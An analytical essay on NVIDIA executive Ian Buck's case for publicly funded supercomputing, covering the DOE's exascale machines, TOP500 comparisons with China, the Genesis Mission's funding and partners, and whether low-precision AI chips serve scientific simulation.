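NVIDIA supplied the GPUs for Titan and Summit but none for the three exascale machines. Intel was the prime contractor for Aurora, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise built Frontier and El Capitan with AMD chips. The DOE had announced the Aurora and Frontier contracts before Buck spoke at GTC DC in November 2019, and AMD's selection for El Capitan followed in March 2020. Merritt and Caulfield report no comment from Buck about the contracts in their accounts of the podcast and the keynote, which is unsurprising because both were NVIDIA publicity.

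Buck tends to argue both that the country needs publicly funded accelerated computing and that NVIDIA's products are the way to get it. The exascale program supports the first claim much better than the second. All three machines get most of their speed from GPUs, and scientists use them for work that smaller computers can't do in a reasonable time, but the GPUs came from NVIDIA's competitors. The spending Buck requested in 2018 could therefore be worthwhile even if his company got none of it, which is a reason not to dismiss his request as a plea for sales.

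None of this means NVIDIA's chips were unsuitable. They power Germany's JUPITER Booster, the first exascale machine outside the United States on the TOP500 list. They also power the three most energy-efficient systems in the June 2026 ranking. Those three are small, and according to TOP500, small installations tend to be slightly more efficient than large ones with the same technology. But the most efficient of them uses the equivalent of less than 14 megawatts per exaflops, less than any of the DOE's exascale machines.

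Changing suppliers meant extra work for laboratories, partly because programs written in CUDA, which Buck invented, run only on NVIDIA's GPUs. A laboratory that had written its software in CUDA for Summit had to convert it for Frontier. Lois Curfman McInnes, a computational scientist at Argonne, said on the DOE podcast that her colleagues had built software layers to let programs run efficiently on different kinds of hardware. The project also made its software available to universities and companies. This work was a sensible use of public money, since a laboratory that can move its programs can choose between suppliers the next time it buys a computer.

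### Whether the United States still leads

At the hearing, Buck warned that the United States must not let other countries overtake it. Five years later, the DOE's Office of Science asked its outside advisers on computing, the Advanced Scientific Computing Advisory Committee (ASCAC), how the country compared with its competitors. The 2023 report by an ASCAC subcommittee, led by Jack Dongarra, opens by stating that the United States is "no longer the unambiguous leader" in high-performance computing, because Japan, the European Union and China had machines on a par with America's fastest. A later finding is milder, concluding that the United States "retains its leadership" for now but that the gap has closed substantially. The two statements are compatible if the lead was small and hard to verify, but a politician quoting only one could give a very different impression.

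The subcommittee recommended more money for DOE laboratories, and it had an interest in doing so because several of its members worked there. But it also had members based in Japan, Germany and Saudi Arabia, and it gave concrete reasons why falling behind would matter. For example, when Japan's Earth Simulator was the world's fastest computer, from 2002 to 2004, many American teams developed their programs on it and had to give the Japanese their code in return.

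The advisers were more worried about keeping staff than about machines. Research funding in the DOE's computing program had been "relatively flat" over the previous decade (the same words Buck used in 2018, though here they describe only one program) and was now falling in real terms. The Exascale Computing Project had taken an average of 43 percent of the research budget, and over half from 2017 to 2019. It was ending with nothing to replace it, so technology companies that paid better might hire away the laboratory staff it had trained. Buck had asked for research funding and faster supercomputers as though they went together, but they partly competed for the program's budget, most of which went to facilities.

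ASCAC also explained why the DOE couldn't simply rent its computing from cloud companies, a question that Buck's remark about $3 cloud supercomputers had left open. In a large simulation, each processor handles a piece of the problem and repeatedly exchanges results with others, so a slow connection can hold up the whole calculation. Scientific computing centers design their networks to keep those delays short, while cloud companies design theirs for a changing mix of commercial jobs. The subcommittee concluded that moving the DOE's work to the cloud was generally not feasible, although the laboratories could adopt some of the companies' technology.

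### Why China's machines are hard to count

American laboratories still held the top three places on the TOP500 list in November 2025. In June 2026, LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, became the first Chinese machine to lead the list since 2017. It kept first place in November, when the top ten did not change (TOP500, 2026). By this measure, another country has overtaken the United States, as Buck warned, even though Congress paid for the American supercomputers.

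Across the whole list, the United States has 163 of the 500 systems, more than any other country, while China has 18 and ranks seventh, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China had 30 in June, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026). China is very unlikely to have lost 12 large computers in five months. A system drops off the list when enough faster ones enter, so a country that submits few new machines will appear to decline however many it builds.

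Submission is voluntary, and China stopped submitting systems in 2023 after years of American restrictions on chip exports, according to Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026). ASCAC noted that Chinese scientists had meanwhile been presenting results from exascale calculations without disclosing what the machines could do. The subcommittee also repeated a report that China might have ten exascale computers by 2025, but the list now shows one. The public record doesn't show whether the forecast was wrong or some of the machines are secret. Addison Snell, who runs a research firm that studies supercomputers, told Reuters he was surprised by China's decision to submit LineShine, not by its speed.

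The TOP500 also undercounts American capacity, because most of the big cloud companies don't submit their AI systems. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told Reuters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if they did. His claim is hard to verify because companies build those systems for low-precision arithmetic, not for Linpack. But Reuters also cited a 2025 study that found that one private AI system, xAI's Colossus, was probably already more powerful than El Capitan. The TOP500 is therefore a reasonable guide to the machines that countries choose to disclose for scientific simulation, but it is poor evidence of who leads in AI, the subject of the hearing where Buck gave his warning.

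## The Genesis Mission and Buck's case in 2026

In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a DOE program to speed up scientific research with AI. It funds the two things Buck asked Congress for in 2018, research and faster computers, and NVIDIA is one of its largest partners. By 2026 Buck was promoting a program his company already worked on, including at one event alongside the cabinet secretary in charge of it.

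### Grants and partners

*Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. Scientific productivity has no standard measure, so it will be hard to tell whether the mission succeeds. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that the DOE chose its first 278 projects in July 2026, and that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said federal agencies were committing more than $5 billion.

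Research grants seem to be a small part of that sum. The DOE's main call for proposals offered $293 million, and twelve larger, second-phase awards in October totaled $159 million, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026). Even if the two amounts don't overlap, together they are less than a tenth of the $5 billion. Some of the work fits Buck's 2018 argument that industry neglects science with little commercial use, such as an MIT-led team's calculations of how fundamental particles behave. But another award went to a team led by Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, for a computer replica of its own reactor.

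Companies are involved in most of the program. Large teams had to include a private partner to apply, and the teams that won the first awards included more companies than universities, laboratories or nonprofits (Wilkinson, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, 2026). Buck said in December that NVIDIA was working on more than 170 first-phase projects and all 14 second-phase ones (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). That is roughly three in five of the first-phase projects.

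Zhang writes that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who leads the mission, has rejected reports that his office is diverting other research money to it. Gil runs both the mission and the science budget, so his denial doesn't settle the matter. The concern is reasonable because the exascale project earlier took a large share of the DOE's computing research money.

### Who pays for Equinox and Solstice

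The Department of Energy and NVIDIA announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory in October 2025, a month before the executive order. Equinox has 10,000 GPUs and Solstice will have 100,000. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) describes a new model with "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry". NVIDIA (2025) states that Solstice will include "industry investments and use cases". Neither release gives a price or explains how the partners will divide the cost or the computing time.

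A DOE official was more specific about a similar deal with AMD. The department would host the computers, the companies would provide the machines and the capital, and both sides would share the computing power, according to The Star's *Exclusive-US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025). If Solstice follows those terms, taxpayers will pay much less up front than they did for Summit, but scientists will get only part of the computing power. Outsiders can't judge whether that is a good bargain without knowing the size of the scientists' share.

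The Department of Energy promised scientists "from Argonne and across the country" access to the machines, and Argonne's director said the laboratory was preparing thousands of researchers to use them. Oracle, the third partner, agreed to let researchers use its own NVIDIA systems in the meantime.

### Buck's conversation with Chris Wright

In May 2026 Buck and Energy Secretary Chris Wright spoke for half an hour at the AI+ Expo, run by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American technology leadership. NVIDIA summarized the conversation in *Powering the Next American Century*. "NVIDIA is 100% committed and invested in Genesis," Buck said, citing two decades of building supercomputers with the national laboratories. That overstates the history of the machines, because Titan, the laboratories' first flagship machine with NVIDIA GPUs, opened in 2012. The research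 connection does go back to Buck's time at Stanford.

His main argument was about access. He said NVIDIA was building, "for all of world science to go get access to", the same hardware and software that "all the major AI labs" use. Both claims are a little too broad. Google has trained its Gemini models mainly on chips it designed itself, and the DOE's announcement promised access only to American scientists. Buck's case to Congress in 2018 had not included this argument for wider access.

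Buck had described the exchange differently in an August 2025 interview with AIwire, saying that "what was bespoke to the supercomputing market is becoming mainstream". He meant that commercial data centers were adopting liquid cooling and fast networks from scientific machines. He expected AI to change science through biology and healthcare, climate simulation, and robots that run experiments, but didn't mention the national laboratories or public money. His climate example was Earth-2, an NVIDIA product that he said could make forecasts thousands of times faster than traditional methods. In 2018 he had cited climate research as an example of work with little commercial application. NVIDIA's investment suggests that industry will do more of it than he expected then.

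### The physics model

As an example of how scientists would use these tools, Buck cited an open NVIDIA model trained on 1.5 million physics papers. Developers then fine-tuned the model for fusion by training it further on 100,000 papers about the subject. DOE researchers can ask the resulting AI agent questions about their work.

This may well be useful, but it doesn't require a machine like Solstice. A rough estimate shows why.

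- A paper contains perhaps 10,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads, so 1.5 million papers contain about 15 billion.
- Training takes about six operations per token for each adjustable number in the model. For a model with 100 billion of these numbers, that is 9 × 10²¹ operations.
- If each of Equinox's 10,000 GPUs sustained one petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, the machine would finish in 900 seconds, or 15 minutes.

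Even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, Equinox would still need only about a day. Most of the computing goes into training the general model that developers start from and answering questions once thousands of scientists use the agent. Buck's example therefore supports giving scientists good models and steady access to GPUs. A scientific model too large to train on Equinox would be a better argument for putting 100,000 GPUs in one place, but he didn't describe one.

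### Energy as the new limit

Wright argued that the United States had barely increased its electricity production in 20 years and would slow down AI if it didn't fix the grid. Buck talked about efficiency, saying that NVIDIA had increased performance 30 times and performance per watt 25 times from the Hopper generation of chips to Blackwell. NVIDIA introduced those figures in 2024 as upper limits for running very large language models, so they don't apply to computing in general, especially not to double-precision calculations.

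Better efficiency also won't necessarily reduce the electricity data centers use. Buck told AIwire that a tenfold gain makes today's work ten times cheaper while giving developers ten times the computing capability for the next generation of AI. If developers use all of that capability, electricity use stays the same, and it rises if cheaper computing attracts more customers. Efficiency is a good reason to replace old chips, but it doesn't solve the shortage Wright described.

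Wright also said that AI could shorten the studies needed to connect power plants to the grid from years to weeks or hours. This is one of the mission's easier promises to check, because grid operators know how long their studies take.

### Testing the 5,000-exaflops claim

Buck said that Solstice would reach 5,000 exaflops, "five times larger than the entire TOP500 supercomputer list combined". That is 50 petaflops each when divided among 100,000 GPUs. Tom's Hardware lists the same speed for NVIDIA's Rubin GPU in the 4-bit NVFP4 format.

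Four bits have only 16 possible patterns. In NVFP4, these represent zero, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each positive or negative, and every group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor that multiplies them all. Such coarse rounding often does little harm to a trained neural network's answers. The 50-petaflops rating also depends on sparsity, meaning the chip can skip some multiplications by zero. The speeds in the table are the GPU's listed speeds multiplied by 100,000. The last row comes from a specification table published by Wccftech.

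| Arithmetic | One Rubin GPU (petaflops) | 100,000 GPUs (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit, running a model, with sparsity | 50 | 5,000 |
| 4-bit, training | 35 | 3,500 |
| 8-bit, training | 17.5 | 1,750 |
| 16-bit | 4 | 400 |
| 64-bit | 0.033 | 3.3 |
| 64-bit matrix multiplication, emulated | 0.2 | 20 |

*State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (Balci, 2026) gives a combined double-precision score of 14.99 exaflops for the TOP500 list that was current when Buck spoke. Dividing 5,000 exaflops by that total gives a ratio of 333, so Buck evidently used another method to get "five times." His figure implies a total of about 1,000 exaflops for the list, or 67 times its Linpack score. He may have added up the low-precision speeds of the listed machines. That would be a much fairer method, and the result is plausible, since even Summit's 16-bit peak was 22 times its Linpack score. But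 he gave no method, and newer GPUs differ in which short formats they support, so nobody can check the figure.

The claim that Solstice would be larger than all the other supercomputers combined is wrong in double precision. Its peak speed of 3.3 exaflops would be only about a fifth of the list's total, which is based on measured speeds. If Solstice reached 74 percent of its peak on Linpack, as Summit did, it would score about 2.4 exaflops, slightly ahead of China's LineShine at 2.2. That would still make it one of the world's fastest machines for simulation.

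In October 2025 NVIDIA planned to build Solstice with Blackwell GPUs and said the two Argonne machines would together deliver 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance", or 20 petaflops per GPU. By May the design used the newer Rubin chips instead. The number of GPUs stayed at 100,000, but the advertised speed more than doubled.

### Whether AI chips are bad for simulation

Many scientists at the laboratories still need double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic. In the eight years from Summit's V100 to Rubin, 64-bit speed has grown less than fivefold, while 16-bit speed has grown about 36-fold. A laboratory that buys the newest GPU is therefore paying mostly for improvements that its older programs can't use.

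NVIDIA's answer is emulation, which builds an accurate multiplication out of many rough ones. It works like long multiplication. Someone who can multiply only single digits can still find 47 × 86 by adding 40 × 80, 40 × 6, 7 × 80 and 7 × 6, which gives exactly 4,042. A 64-bit number has 53 significant bits, so a program can cut it into seven slices of eight bits. Multiplying each slice of one number by each slice of another takes 49 short multiplications. Rubin's 8-bit speed is about 530 times its 64-bit speed, so emulation can still be much faster despite the extra work. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 200 teraflops with emulation, six times what its 64-bit circuits can do.

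Emulation works well for multiplying large tables of numbers, because the program cuts each number into slices once and reuses them thousands of times. It needs more slices, and more time, when a table mixes very large and very small values. It is also little help to programs that don't spend their time multiplying large tables.

But many of those programs are limited by how fast the computer can fetch data from memory. In simulations of fluids or structures, most coefficients are zero, and the computer spends its time fetching the rest. LineShine leads the world on HPCG, a benchmark that imitates such work, with 22 petaflops, according to TOP500, which is 1 percent of its Linpack score. Rubin can fetch 22 terabytes a second, or 2.75 trillion 64-bit numbers, which leaves time for 12 operations on each. A typical calculation of this kind does only two, so faster 64-bit circuits would sit idle.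 Galen Shipman, chief architect of advanced systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory, listed memory bandwidth first among the unmet needs the laboratory had worked on with NVIDIA (NNSA, 2026).

The objection is therefore strongest for programs between these two types, which do many accurate operations on each number without multiplying large tables, as some simulations of burning fuel or colliding particles do. A laboratory would have to measure its own programs to know how many are of this kind.

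Sandia National Laboratories is testing an alternative. Its Spectra machine has 64 nodes with accelerators from NextSilicon, an Israeli company whose chips rearrange their circuits while a program runs to suit its most frequent calculations. In May 2026 NextSilicon announced that Spectra had met all of Sandia's acceptance requirements (*Spectra Supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories Achieves Full System Acceptance*). This means that a small machine works as promised on some of the laboratory's real programs, but it doesn't establish that NextSilicon's chips are faster or cheaper than GPUs, or that they would work in a system a hundred times larger. Meanwhile, according to Sandia Lab News, Sandia has installed Cronus, its largest system with current NVIDIA chips, even though most of the laboratory's computing is high-precision modeling.

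AMD's MI430, planned for a future Oak Ridge machine called Discovery, is a specialized version of the company's AI chip with more of the features that simulation needs. This is some evidence against Buck's 2018 view that one chip for everything is better than specialized ones.

### Public machines and private ones

Solstice will be large for a public computer but not for a private one. By early 2025, xAI's Colossus had about 200,000 AI chips, which together could do roughly 200 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. Solstice, at 400 exaflops, would be about twice as fast as Colossus was then. But companies are buying the new chips planned for Solstice much faster than the government is.

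Buck himself supplied the best evidence of this in his keynote at GTC DC on 1 December 2026, which he gave in place of Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. He said that American investment in AI infrastructure had reached $600 billion that year and that NVIDIA was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, according to 陈 (2026), *黄仁勋缺席华盛顿GTC，英伟达高管力推“14天建成数据中心*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. At 72 GPUs per rack, that is more than 72,000 GPUs a month. All of Solstice equals about six weeks of shipments, and the $5 billion in federal commitments is less than 1 percent of that year's American investment in AI infrastructure.

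The government can't match this, and Gil doesn't plan to. He said in December that the laboratories would adapt existing models with their own data instead of building leading models themselves, EconoTimes reports. He also estimated that, to keep costs down, about three quarters of the tokens used by the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers would have to come from open models hosted by outside providers. This is more modest than what NVIDIA announced in 2025, when it said the Argonne machines would let scientists "develop and train new frontier models".

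Public supercomputers still have uses that larger private ones don't replace. Argonne plans to connect its computers directly to instruments such as its Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility, so that scientists can analyze an experiment while it runs. Weapons laboratories need computers they control. A public laboratory can also give months of computing time to a project with no customers. These uses are good reasons for the government to own some large machines, but they give it little reason to own the largest.

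### Who supplies whom

NVIDIA won none of the exascale contracts, but seven of the machines announced in October 2025 use its chips. Besides Equinox and Solstice, Argonne is to get Tara, Minerva and Janus, and Los Alamos is to get Mission and Vision, according to MeriTalk. AMD supplies the chips for two machines at Oak Ridge.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | Live in November 2026 |
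| Equinox | Argonne | NVIDIA Blackwell | Under installation in May 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | No public date in the 2025 announcements |
| Mission and Vision | Los Alamos | NVIDIA Vera Rubin | Full deployment in 2027 and 2028 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430 | Delivery in 2028, operation in 2029 |

*AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) describes Lux as "the first Genesis Mission supercomputer" to go live. The Department of Energy had expected to deploy it in early 2026, so it opened late, but apparently still before Equinox. The mission's first new computer therefore used chips from AMD, NVIDIA's main competitor, as Frontier had.

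In October 2026 Huang announced that NVIDIA would put $1 billion into American science over five years. EconoTimes dates the commitment to July and describes it as computing resources, staff and expertise. Wilkinson reports that the pledge was the largest part of $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits from 11 companies, ahead of $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. *NVIDIA's $1 Billion Plan Aims To Supercharge America's AI Science Race* (Lilly, 2026) reports that NVIDIA hasn't published an itemized breakdown.

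NVIDIA's pledge to give something back makes it harder to see Buck's arguments as only a way to get public money for his company. But a company can value donated computing at the price it would charge a customer, which may be far above its own cost. NVIDIA also gains when scientists write programs for its chips, unless the laboratories keep that software portable, as the exascale project tried to do.
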